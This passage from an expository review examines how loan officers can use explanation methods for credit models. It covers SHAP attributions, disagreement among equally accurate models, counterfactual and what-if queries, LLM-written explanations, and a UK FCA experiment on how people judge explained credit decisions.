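Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors occur widely in real data, and give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Baseline blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age, and an attribution method then assigns importance to age. Credit data could contain similar pairs, such as income and the local cost of living, but how often they mislead loan officers is an open question. The newest experiment in this line of research, in *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), used photographs of cats and dogs. Five attribution methods highlighted a watermark in the picture whether or not it had been useful for telling the animals apart during training. The methods seem to have responded to sharp edges, which have no obvious counterpart in a table of credit data.

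### Three questions about one late payment

An officer who sees "late payment, +0.9" might want to know what moved the score, whether the model is right to give a late payment so much weight, and whether this applicant will repay. Each question needs different evidence, though the three are easy to confuse.

An officer who asks what moved the score is asking about the model. For a logistic model, the explanation's list of features answers the question, as long as the officer knows the reference values the applicant was compared with. For a complicated model, it is safer to change an entry in the application and look at the new score.

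To check whether the weight is right, the lender has to compare default rates between borrowers with and without late payments who are otherwise alike. The attribution can't settle this because it is calculated from the model's weights. If the model exaggerates the importance of late payments, their contribution will be larger. Suppose the correct coefficient were 0.5 instead of 1.0, with the average log-odds unchanged. The late payment would then contribute +0.45, and the applicant's probability of default would be 26% instead of 35%. The model would have overstated this applicant's risk, but the rejection would still be warranted at a cutoff of 20%.

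Whether this applicant will repay depends on circumstances that differ among people with the same record. Suppose the officer asks about the late payment and hears that the applicant was in hospital that month. The list of features may well have prompted the question, but any reason to expect repayment comes from the hospital stay and what the lender knows about how people repay after one.

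## Evidence that can justify reversing a rejection

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify a reversal by the lender's own standards: disagreement among equally good models, errors in the applicant's record, and relevant facts that the model never received, such as the hospital stay. The first two bear on whether the record warrants a rejection, but only the missing facts can separate this applicant from others with the same record.

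### When equally good models disagree

Building a credit model involves many choices, some based on knowledge of lending, such as which features to include, and some arbitrary, such as the random seed used in training. Different choices can produce models that predict about equally well overall but give the same applicant different decisions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

To measure it for one applicant, a lender can repeat its model-building process 100 times and count the decisions. Suppose 70 models reject the applicant and 30 approve. Theorem 4 of Freiesleben and colleagues gives a lower bound on the chance that a model from this process makes an unwarranted decision:

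P(unwarranted decision) ≥ min{ P(approve), P(reject) }

Here, 70 models reject the applicant and 30 approve, so at least 30 are wrong, whichever decision the applicant's features warrant. A model drawn at random therefore has an estimated chance of at least 30% of being wrong about this applicant. This estimated bound tends to be too low when there are few models. If the training process is equally likely to produce a model that approves an applicant as one that rejects them, the true bound is 50%, but a lender that trains only ten models will get an estimate of about 38% on average.

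The theorem describes the draw before anyone knows its result, whereas the officer already has a rejection. If rejection is warranted, the 30 mistaken models are the ones that would have approved, so the officer's rejection is correct. Concluding that this rejection has a 30% chance of being unwarranted requires a further assumption, for example that one of the 100 models is exactly right and each is equally likely to be that one. Freiesleben and colleagues say that all the models have an equal claim to the truth, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

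It also assumes that the applicant's features are correct, that the lender's model is a random draw from the process, and that the lender has no good reason to think its model is better than the others. Many lenders would dispute the last two assumptions. For example, a lender might require that estimated risk never fall as late payments rise, and discard every model that breaks this rule.

Data can sometimes resolve disagreement between models too. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses data held back from training to correct models, which reduces disagreement but loses some accuracy. The "Rashomon set" is the set of equally good models. If such data favour one model for applicants like this one, the models weren't equally good for those applicants. But a lender has few repayment records for the kind of applicant it rejects, so this remedy is weakest for the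 people an officer would most like to know about.

The count of 30 in 100 also doesn't show how far apart the models' estimates are. With the 20% cutoff and four-to-one costs from earlier, suppose 70 models estimate a 22% probability of default and 30 estimate 18%. Lending to 100 such applicants would gain 10 units if the 30 models were right and lose 10 if the 70 were, so a wrong decision would make little difference. If the 70 estimate 35% and the 30 estimate 10%, the same loans would gain 50 units or lose 75. An officer has much more reason to investigate in the second case, and so needs to see the estimates as well as the count.

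Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence that is enough to start a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. If 30 of 100 equally good models would approve an applicant, that seems enough for a review, but it's hard to see why it should overturn a rejection that the other 70 support. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, similarly recommend that organisations involve a person when the share of models in the minority, which they call the conflict ratio, is high.

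The reviewer will still need other evidence about repayment. Even if the models agree that each of 100 applicants has a 35% risk of default, and they are right, rejecting all 100 would turn away about 65 who would have repaid.

### How often credit models disagree

*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) covers nine public credit data sets with between 1,000 and about 250,000 records. On each, Cavus trained up to 20 models of several types and kept those whose AUC was within 5% of the best. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Between 45% and 100% of the models qualified, depending on the data set, so near-equal performance was common.

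Cavus measured how much models disagree about an individual by the share of the other models that contradict the best one. If 70 of 100 models reject an applicant and 30 approve, that share is 30 out of 99 when the best model rejects and 70 out of 99 when it approves. Disagreement was higher for people in the smaller class, which in credit data is usually the defaulters, so an officer shouldn't take a split among models as a sign that the applicant would repay.

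Disagreement also depends on calibration, a routine adjustment that makes estimated probabilities match observed default rates more closely. Cavus found that calibration reduced disagreement among badly calibrated models but could increase it among models already well calibrated. A lender could therefore change the number on the officer's screen by recalibrating its models, even if nothing about the applicant had changed.

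Cavus used a cutoff of 50% throughout. In the data sets, the smaller class makes up between about 5% and 30% of the records, which means few people would have estimates near 50%. A lender that rejects applicants with estimates above 20% would have different borderline applicants, and these results don't measure how many of them would get a split verdict.

Two studies of reoffending, a similar prediction problem, have findings that seem to conflict but can both be true. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 500 decision trees on a well-known US data set and found that for 48% of people at least one tree's prediction differed from the rest. An exhaustive search, which found more than two million trees, raised this to 52%. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found that having many similarly accurate models need not lead to severe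 disagreement about individuals. This is compatible with the first study because the 48% includes anyone for whom even one tree in 500 differed.

Singh and Castillo deal with the models' remaining disagreement by giving each inmate the lowest risk that any model estimates. A lender that did this would approve everyone whom at least one model approves, and training more models could only add approvals. Few lenders would accept that when a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns.

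An officer who sees a disagreement count should also ask how the lender produced the models. Frohnapfel and colleagues built artificial data in which half the cases had outcomes as random as a coin toss. Ten thousand trees trained on the same sample largely agreed even about these cases, while 200 trees trained on random resamples of the data revealed most of the conflict. A count of zero may therefore only mean that the lender didn't vary the data. The count also depends on how much less accurate than the best model a model can be and still count as comparable. In this experiment, the best tree was right 78% of the time, and the comparison included trees up to ten percentage points less accurate, which many lenders would consider worse models.

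### Wrong entries and what-if queries

Errors in the record are better grounds for a reversal because someone can check them on the day of the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues mention an outdated employment status, duplicate entries in a credit history, and a public record that belongs to someone else with the same name.

Under their Theorem 5, the original decision was unwarranted if the applicant can prove the correct values and the model gives a different decision on them. The theorem assumes that the model always gives the decision the features warrant, although the proof needs this only for the corrected record. The assumption is strong, but a lender can hardly object to it while using the same model to reject people. Theorem 4 covers cases where the record is reliable but the model may be wrong, and Theorem 5 covers the reverse, so neither applies when both are in doubt.

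To find out whether a correction matters, Freiesleben and colleagues propose what-if queries, which let applicants enter a limited number of alternative values and see the model's estimates. An officer with this access could start before finding any error, by asking how wrong each entry would have to be to change the decision. For the applicant at 35%, with the other entries left alone, the answers are:

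| Entry | On file | Contribution | Model approves at | A mistake that could explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1 | +0.9 | 0 | The payment belongs to someone else |
| Card utilisation | 75% | +0.7 | 35% or less | The file shows an old, lower card limit |
| Length of credit history | 2 years | +0.3 | 18 years or more | The bureau has not linked older accounts |
| Annual income | 46,000 | −0.3 | 62,000 or more | The file omits a second salary |

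As in the earlier call to the credit bureau, the officer can use the attribution to decide which records to check first, in this case the late payment and the card balance.

An officer who checks entries from the largest positive contribution down can, however, miss an important error. Income lowers this applicant's score, so the officer would reach it last, if at all. Yet if the file omits a second salary of 16,000, the correct probability of default is 19.8% and the model recommends approval. The size of a contribution is a poor guide to how likely the entry is to be wrong. The officer can use what-if queries to find which errors would change the recommendation, then judge which of those are plausible. If a query returns an approval, the officer has reason to look for a payslip, but only the payslip can justify changing the record.

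### Why one counterfactual is seldom enough

Huang and Grote ask whether a counterfactual explanation gives a rejected applicant grounds to demand a review. In their hypothetical example, a bank rejects Aisha's mortgage application because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her with a ratio below some figure, and she knows hers is already below it, she has found the error. But many changes would have reversed the decision, and the bank may tell her about a different one, such as a larger deposit. Huang and Grote's better solution is to show Aisha the record and ask whether it is right. They think this would catch any input error, but that is too optimistic. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that applicants can miss mistakes even in information they entered themselves.

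Someone who suspects discrimination needs to know whether the decision would have been different with another sex or ethnicity, but explanations meant to help people get a loan next time focus on things they can change. Testing each characteristic separately isn't enough, because a model might still reject an applicant after a change of sex or ethnicity alone, but approve after both. Testing every combination takes three queries for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten, even if each has only one alternative value. A lender that chooses which explanation to give can also avoid ones that reflect badly on it.

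Huang and Grote therefore propose that applicants submit several queries of their own to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the model and the field. They compare the case worker to a doctor, who knows which questions to ask about a headache that the patient can't explain. The number of queries would have to be limited, because an outsider with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Applicants could use their queries to check for the most likely errors first, or spread them over different kinds of error.

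Huang and Grote propose this but don't test it. They also restrict their analysis to fully automated decisions, so it doesn't directly cover a rejection that an officer has reviewed. Still, an officer could do much of the case worker's job. The privacy argument for limiting queries is weaker for the lender's own staff, and the officer can ask the applicant about each answer. But the officer works for the lender, and Huang and Grote want someone who will help the applicant build a case against the lender.

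### Facts the model never received

If the record is correct and the models agree, the remaining ground for reversing a rejection is what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, a fact outside the model's features that would change the decision if the lender considered it. They regard it as the closest an applicant can usually get to showing that a rejection is wrongful.

Suppose that 20 of the earlier 100 applicants, who had a 35% default rate, have signed contracts for better jobs. Three of these 20 would default, as would 32 of the other 80. Lending to the 20 would earn 17 units and lose 12, so the contracts justify approving them, which avoids wrongly rejecting 17 good applicants. The other 48 good applicants remain among the 80, where the default rate is 40%.

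The attribution would not lead the officer to the contract, because none of the four features concerns future employment. An officer who asks only about those features may never learn of the contract.

If the explanation lists a late payment that belongs to someone else, the officer can correct the entry and rerun the model. If the late payment is genuine but happened during a hospital stay, there is nothing to correct, and rerunning the model won't take the stay into account. Huang and Grote give a similar medical example, in which a model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan, presumably because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. Learning that the prediction depended on diet helps only because the patient knows about the disorder and its effects.

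In lending, the hard part is working out how much such a fact should count. The officer in the example needs to know that the default rate with a signed contract is 15%, but a lender that has never recorded contracts doesn't have that figure. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that applicants will have to argue why the fact matters, and that the result will often be a negotiation. They think lenders should be most open to negotiating when the model predicts poorly or its prediction for the applicant is uncertain. Negotiation still won't correct some wrongful rejections, such as that of an applicant who would have repaid only because of a later lottery win.

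Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of extra facts with Theorem 6, by which an ideal model makes no more wrong decisions on average when it has more information. For the number of mistakes, this is guaranteed only if the lender rejects applicants whose risk of default is above 50%. Suppose a lender with a 20% cutoff approves 200 applicants with a default rate of 15%. It makes 30 mistakes, all of them defaults. A new fact then splits the applicants into 100 with a default rate of 5% and 100 with a rate of 25%. The lender now rejects the riskier half, and its mistakes rise to 80, made up of 5 defaults and 75 wrongful rejections. The extra information is still worth having for the lender, because its profit rises from 50 units to 75, where one unit is the profit on a repaid loan. New facts can only add approvals if officers look for them only after a rejection, but wrongful rejections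 may increase if officers also look into applicants the model approves.

### Showing the officer other borrowers

An officer can also judge a rejection by looking at what happened to similar people. To find them, Arya and colleagues use a method called ProtoDash, which picks a small and varied set from the lender's data and gives each person a weight. For every feature, the toolkit also calculates how close the two people are:

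similarity = exp( −|difference| / standard deviation )

If a past borrower used 65% of a card limit, the applicant uses 75%, and the standard deviation is 25 points, the gap is 0.4 standard deviations and the similarity is exp(−0.4), or 0.67. Identical values give 1. These numbers measure only how alike two people are. The display becomes evidence about repayment if the lender adds whether each past borrower repaid.

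Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built a display that shows both predictions and outcomes. They used records of about 10,000 home equity credit lines from FICO, the US credit-scoring company. One part of the display gives a rule that summarises past cases. For one applicant, the rule was that the model predicted a high risk of default for all 700 people who had an external risk score of 63 or less and used at least 73% of their revolving credit.

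The software searches for conditions under which the model always made the same prediction, and it does not use data on whether people repaid. An officer could easily misread the 700 cases as 700 defaults, but the rule would be the same if the model were wrong about half of them. The rule can show an officer that the model treats similar applicants consistently, but it gives no reason to think the treatment is right.

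Only the second part of the display could reveal a mistaken prediction. It lists the five past cases most similar to the applicant among those that satisfy the rule, with the prediction for each beside what actually happened. In the published example, the model predicted "Bad" for all five, but one turned out "Good", meaning the borrower never fell 90 days behind in the first two years.

However, even if the five cases were a random sample, four bad outcomes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%. The table also includes only cases with the same prediction as the applicant, so it leaves out similar people for whom the model predicted a low risk. The share of all 700 who fell behind would be more useful, because it would estimate the rate for that group to within about four percentage points. It would help the officer check the model's estimate, but not pick out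 the good applicants.

Chen and colleagues could show repayment outcomes because everyone in the FICO data had received credit. A working lender will have rejected most of the people who closely resemble a rejected applicant, so it would have no repayment records for them.

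## Tests of explanation methods on credit data

A lender has few repayment records for the people it rejects, but it can still test an explanation against the model, because the model will score any record someone enters. Researchers have used this to check whether the listed reasons stay the same when the model or the reference changes, and whether changing a listed feature changes the decision. A good result shows that the list describes the model faithfully, but these tests involve no officers, so they don't show whether reading the list helps officers find more good applicants.

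### Same decision, different reasons

An officer may read the top feature on the list as the reason this applicant is risky. If that is right, a different model that predicts about as well and makes the same decision should put the same feature on top. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, tested this on 24 public data sets. The study used logistic regression and four tree models: random forest, which averages many separately built trees, and XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which use boosting, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It kept only the test cases on which all five models made the same prediction, about 68% on average, and compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

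In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models but only 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. The two lists of top three features, which an officer would look at first, differed by at least one feature in 77% of comparisons and had none in common in 8%.

Tree models and logistic models can disagree because only tree models pick up interactions between features automatically, such as the extra risk when someone both pays late and runs a card near its limit. Thackshanaramana argues that more data won't remove this disagreement if features do interact.

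The 35.4% is not an estimate for lenders, because only two of the data sets are clearly about credit and the study gives no separate SHAP results for them. Logistic regression was also somewhat less accurate, at 79% against 82% to 83% for the tree models. In addition, the models agreed only on the decision, not on the probability. If one model gives an applicant a probability of 55% and another gives 90%, both may reject the applicant, but the contributions have to add up to different totals, so some difference between the lists is expected.

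The study's random-seed control is weaker than it looks. XGBoost models trained with different seeds gave identical rankings, while the rankings from XGBoost and logistic regression, trained on the same data, had a correlation of 0.37. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably reproduced the same model. XGBoost and LightGBM are a better comparison. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, so even two very similar methods differ somewhat.

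A lender that has trained several models can at least identify the applicants this affects. Thackshanaramana averages the correlations between the models' lists for one applicant. When four models had an average above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. A low average would be a sign to the officer that the top line depends on the choice of model. A high average is less informative, because models trained on the same data can all give weight to a feature that predicts nothing by itself, such as the season in the overdraft example.

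### The leading reason depends on the reference

The reasons can also change when the model stays the same. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit bureau records in which they knew every applicant's true risk of default. They trained an XGBoost model on 100,000 records, set the cutoff to reject the riskiest 20%, and sorted the features into six groups. They repeated this five times, each time explaining 400 rejections by comparing each applicant with 50 others who had only just passed.

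They chose the 50 references in two ways: by drawing them at random from everyone just below the cutoff, and by taking the people in that band whom the model's trees most often sorted together with the rejected applicant. Switching from the random references to the similar ones changed the leading reason for 32% of rejected applicants.

One of these applicants had an account at least 90 days overdue, had last paid late a month earlier, and was using 53% of a revolving credit limit of $30,809. (Revolving credit is credit that people can draw on repeatedly, such as a card.) The contributions, in log-odds, were:

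| Feature group | Compared with random passing applicants | Compared with similar passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit history | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Instalment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public records | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap (before rounding) | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random references used an average of 53% of their credit limits, the same as the applicant, so card use could hardly explain why they passed and the applicant didn't. Only 54% of them had any late payments. The similar references had all paid late, but they used just 27% of their limits, which made card use the main difference from the applicant.

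An officer who saw the first list would ask about the overdue account, and one who saw the second would ask about the card balance. Both lists correctly explain the rejection, but the first compares the applicant with a typical borderline case that passed, and the second with other late payers who passed. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was unusually large, so the 32% is a better guide to how much the reference usually matters, at least in their simulation.

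### When the right answer is known

The same simulation provides the best evidence in favour of attributions. Sudjianto and Burakov wrote the true risk function themselves, so they could compare its attributions with those of the XGBoost model. With the references held fixed, the leading reason was the same in both for 93% of rejected applicants. The leading reasons from LightGBM and CatBoost models also matched the XGBoost model's for 94% to 97% of rejected applicants.

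This is far more reassuring than Thackshanaramana's results, but the two tests differ a good deal. Sudjianto and Burakov compared only the top one or two reasons among six groups, while Thackshanaramana compared the order of all features, which numbered 856 in one data set. Some of Thackshanaramana's data sets also have only a few hundred records, and Sudjianto and Burakov's comparison included no linear model. Grouping the features probably also increased agreement, because a card's limit, balance and utilisation carry overlapping information, and two models can divide the weight among them differently but give the group the same total.

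The simulated model also performed almost as well as the true risk function, with an AUC of 0.863 to 0.869 compared with 0.865 to 0.870. The simulation didn't test a badly specified model, and a real lender doesn't know how close its own model is to the truth.

The applicant in the table also had a credit history of more than 24 years, which counted as a disadvantage, with an attribution of +0.40 against the random references. Most officers would think the model was wrong. But it is correct in the simulated world, where the true risk function includes a rule that a short history lowers the risk of people who use much of their credit. The attribution calculated from that true function was +0.46. Sudjianto and Burakov don't claim that real borrowers behave like this, but the example shows that an attribution can contradict common sense because the model has found a real pattern.

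Even in this favourable case, about 68% of the rejections were wrongful, because the rejected applicants' true probability of default averaged 32%.

Sudjianto and Burakov propose conditional weight of evidence, which comes closer to what an officer wants to know. It measures how much one feature changes the odds of default once the rest of the record is known. Suppose applicants with the same other entries default 10% of the time, and adding this applicant's card use raises the figure to 20%. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and the weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81. Calculating it doesn't require choosing passing applicants. For the applicant in the table, it was +2.01 for late payments and +1.05 for revolving credit, so both counted against the applicant.

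A lender would have to estimate these numbers from the people it approved in the past, which changes them. In the simulation, an earlier lending policy had rejected many people with late payments or heavy card use. Late payments were therefore rarer among the people it accepted than among all applicants with otherwise similar records, so a late payment counted more heavily against an applicant. For applicants the current model rejects, using past borrowers instead of all applicants raised the evidence from late payments by 0.74 on average and the evidence from revolving credit by 0.54. An officer reviewing these rejections would see an overstated case against the applicants.

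### Two rejections with the same list

Attributions also leave out how features combine to produce a decision. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) trained a logistic regression on 70% of a set of 71,938 three-year LendingClub loans, all at 13% interest. They simulated a lender that rejects anyone with an estimated default risk above 23%. To give SHAP the best chance, they used it to explain the decision itself (1 for rejection, 0 for approval) instead of the probability. For each rejection they also looked for counterfactual explanations, defined as the smallest sets of features that would turn the rejection into an approval if set to their average values.

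SHAP ranked the same features as most important for two of the rejected applications, Loan 1 and Loan 4, with the loan amount first. But Loan 1 had six counterfactual explanations and Loan 4 had fifteen, and the only one they shared was a smaller loan. An average income would have been enough to get Loan 4 approved, whereas Loan 1 would have needed another change as well, such as a longer credit history.

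This matters to an officer who suspects that the file omits a second salary. Loan 4's applicant earned about $15,000 less than average, and an extra $15,000 of income would reverse the rejection. Loan 1's applicant earned about $9,000 less than average, but would still be rejected with an extra $9,000. The officer could not learn this difference from the SHAP bars for the two loans.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues then allowed only the loan amount and income to vary for Loan 4. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and changing either one was enough for approval. When they lowered the cutoff by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the weights stayed at 0.5 each.

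SHAP starts with both features at the average, where the lender approves, and puts in the applicant's real values one at a time. The rejection appears only when the second value goes in under the original cutoff, but as soon as the first goes in under the stricter one. Each feature goes first in half the orders and second in the other half, so SHAP gives the same weights for both lenders.

The explanations for these loans also depended on the reference values used to replace an applicant's entries. Fernández-Loría and colleagues tried replacing each entry with a value predicted from the applicant's other entries, instead of the overall average. They made these predictions with regressions fitted to applicants the system would approve. The loan amount then no longer appeared in the explanations, and low income became the only explanation for three of the four rejections they examined. They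 conclude that similar applicants ask for similar amounts.

A simpler cause is that the other entries include the monthly instalment, which determines the loan amount almost exactly when all loans have the same interest rate and length. The regression therefore predicts close to the amount the applicant asked for, however unusual it is. Treating the instalment and the loan amount as one feature, as Sudjianto and Burakov do with a card's limit, balance and utilisation, would avoid this.

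### Rejections that no listed feature can reverse

In the LendingClub example, changing the top feature would at least have brought an approval. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often such changes work. A feature's responsiveness is the share of permitted changes to it that would turn the rejection into an approval. In one of their examples, an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Cutting the loans to two or to none would bring an approval, but cutting them to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would bring an approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

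Cheon and colleagues computed these scores for three public data sets: the FICO home equity records, the German Credit data, and a set of 120,268 borrowers known as Give Me Some Credit. They checked whether the four features with the highest SHAP scores included any responsive ones. They chose four because a US regulator recommends giving rejected applicants up to four reasons. The first three columns of figures give percentages of the people each model rejects, according to what it would take to reverse their rejection.

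| Data and model | No permitted change works | One feature is enough | Only joint changes work | SHAP lists with no responsive feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% | 77.3% |
| Home equity, XGBoost | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% | 82.3% |
| German Credit, logistic | 7.4% | 74.2% | 18.3% | 100% |
| German Credit, XGBoost | 11.8% | 68.2% | 20.0% | 99.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic | 15.6% | 72.4% | 12.0% | 46.8% |
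| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 11.5% | 76.0% | 12.5% | 43.3% |

The last column makes SHAP look worse than it is, because no method can list a responsive feature for someone who has none. With the logistic model on the home equity data, 41.0% of rejected applicants had at least one responsive feature. SHAP listed one for 22.7% of all rejected applicants, or a little over half of those it could have helped. But on German Credit, SHAP listed a responsive feature for nobody, although three quarters of the rejected applicants had one. This was partly because it listed features people can't change. Leaving those out reduced the share of lists with no responsive feature from 100% to 65.1%.

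SHAP was not designed to find features that reverse a decision, but an officer who can enter alternative values into the model can find them directly. The results can be strange. When Cheon and colleagues kept the Give Me Some Credit features as continuous numbers, they found an applicant using 99% of the available credit whom the XGBoost model would approve at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less. An officer who saw either result would have good reason to distrust the model, but as in the savings-score example, the result alone doesn't show which of the decisions is wrong.

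These scores measure what an applicant could do before applying again, while an officer wants to know whether today's rejection is a mistake. A rejection that no permitted change can reverse may still rest on an error, such as a wrong age in the file. It may also be wrong even when every entry is correct. Cheon and colleagues give an invented example with 70 applicants aged 60 or over, 20 of whom would repay. The most accurate model rejects all 70, however much they have saved. The 20 who would repay can do nothing to change the prediction, and a list of reasons that included low savings would lead some of them to save more in vain.

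### A lender can choose its explanation

If the reasons depend on the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model and the reference data, a lender has some control over the reasons because it can pick all of these. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this makes such explanations unsuitable when the lender and the reader have opposing interests, as when an applicant wants to contest a rejection. A complicated model has no single true reason for its decision, so an outsider can't show that the lender picked the wrong explanation. The lender can get convenient reasons without falsifying anything, by choosing a respectable method that happens to give them.

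Bordt and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations on the German Credit data. With a common type of complex model, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. For a typical applicant on whom a boosted-tree model and a logistic regression agreed, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the boosted trees also worked for the logistic regression.

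Their examples of attributions come from outside credit. In one, they explained a single prediction from income data with four methods, which differed on which features mattered most. They show that a lender could exploit the freedom to choose among such explanations, but they don't document one doing so.

Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful when everyone involved wants the system to work well, such as when developers look for faults in their own model. A loan officer is usually closer to that situation than a rejected applicant. Deliberate manipulation is then less of a worry, but the officer may not know which method and reference somebody chose, perhaps by leaving the software on its default settings. Interests can also differ within a lender. A manager who wants fewer overrides has a reason to prefer the list that makes rejections look most convincing.

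A simpler model removes some of this freedom. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism would not apply to models that people can read directly, though they know of no research that tests such models when interests conflict. Thackshanaramana's results also suggest that simpler models leave less freedom. Six linear models, trained with different methods and settings, had correlations of 0.76 to 0.83 with one another. If a model only adds up the effects of separate features, the order in which SHAP reveals them causes no disagreement.

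Even a lender with a simple model has to settle on one reference and tell its officers what it is. The LendingClub model of Fernández-Loría and colleagues was a plain logistic regression, and the main reason in its explanation still shifted from the loan amount to income when the reference changed.

Bordt and colleagues also warn against judging a model by its explanations. On a breast cancer data set, they trained one model to 96% accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels, so it had nothing to learn. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. Because feature attributions can accurately describe a worthless model and don't show how often it is right, a loan officer needs the model's record of correct predictions to judge it.

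### Putting the list into words

A language model can turn a list of feature contributions into a few sentences, which some officers may find easier to read than a bar chart. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' output matches the list they are given. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on data from 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 features, and ranked the features for 500 test loans per model. They then gave these rankings to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked each to return them in a fixed format.

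Of the 3,000 answers, 2,999 had every feature in the right place. In the other, Claude wrote "months" instead of "years" in a feature's name, so a count of delinquencies over the past two years became a count over the past two months. An officer who saw that answer would think the applicant's delinquencies were much more recent than they were.

The results were very different when Geng and colleagues withheld the ranking. The language models saw the applicant's data, the predicted probability and the loan's outcome, and had to name the four features that mattered most to the credit model. On average, they identified between 6% and 23% of these features correctly, depending on the language model and the credit model. Picking four of the 24 features at random would get about 17% right. When the language models were also given two worked examples, the range rose to between 18% and 52%.

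The poor scores are unsurprising because the language models had no access to the credit model and could only guess from general knowledge about lending. All three have since been superseded, but newer language models without that access would also have to guess. The danger for a lender is that such guesses will sound reasonable to a loan officer with the same general knowledge.

A language model's account of its own predictions isn't dependable either. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) used three small open models to estimate directly whether LendingClub borrowers would repay. They also asked each model whether a given feature would help an application, hurt it or make no difference, and computed SHAP contributions from the model's actual predictions. The answers often did not match the contributions. Part of the mismatch may arise because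 the question was about each feature in general, while a SHAP contribution applies to one applicant.

Geng and colleagues asked only for ranked lists, so their near-perfect result doesn't cover the paragraph an officer would read. In a paragraph, a language model must also correctly state whether each feature raised or lowered the risk and by how much, and it may add claims that aren't in the attribution. Software can check the names, signs and sizes against the attribution, but a phrase like "struggles to manage debt" is harder to check. It goes beyond "late payment, +0.9" and might discourage an officer from asking why the payment was late.

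## Controlled experiments with people judging credit decisions

In a controlled experiment on explanations, researchers ask people to judge credit decisions and randomly vary what each person sees beside the decision. If the groups are large and judge differently, the display almost certainly caused the difference. Most participants so far have been members of the public, and only some experiments measured whether people caught wrongful rejections.

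### Five applications for a credit card

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, published a large experiment in February 2025. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, recruited 8,860 UK adults through Prolific, an online panel of paid study participants. Everyone judged the same five credit card applications in random order. For each one, they imagined being the applicant, read a profile they were told to treat as true, and then read the lender's message giving its decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know. The researchers warned participants that the lender's algorithm could make errors and paid them for each correct answer.

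The algorithm was a small decision tree that predicted missed payments. Participants were randomly assigned to four groups of about 2,200 people each, and each group saw a different kind of explanation. The first group saw a data overview, which listed six facts about the applicant, the source of each fact and the average for past applicants, but did not identify which facts the algorithm had used. The second saw a feature list, which showed only the features the algorithm had used for this applicant, how important each one was and whether it raised or lowered the chance of approval. The third saw the feature list with the averages and sources added. The fourth saw this combined version and the exact rule behind the decision, such as rejecting anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts in the past 24 months. Every group received an explanation, so the data overview served as the baseline.

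Two of the decisions were correct: an approval, and the rejection of someone with four debt collection accounts who was using 96% of their credit limit. The other three were mistaken rejections. One came from wrong input data, as the lender's record showed a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. The other two came from flawed decision logic. In the first, the algorithm rejected someone over a single debt collection account and ignored an income of £180,000 and a nearly unused card. In the second, it rejected someone for a late payment, heavy card use and having paid off little of their credit, and ignored an income of £280,000.

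The data overview column below gives the percentage of that group who judged correctly or gave the named answer. The other columns give the difference from that percentage, in percentage points.

| | Data overview | Feature list | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong input data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
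| Flawed logic: relies on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Flawed logic: ignores a relevant feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Knew which feature mattered most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
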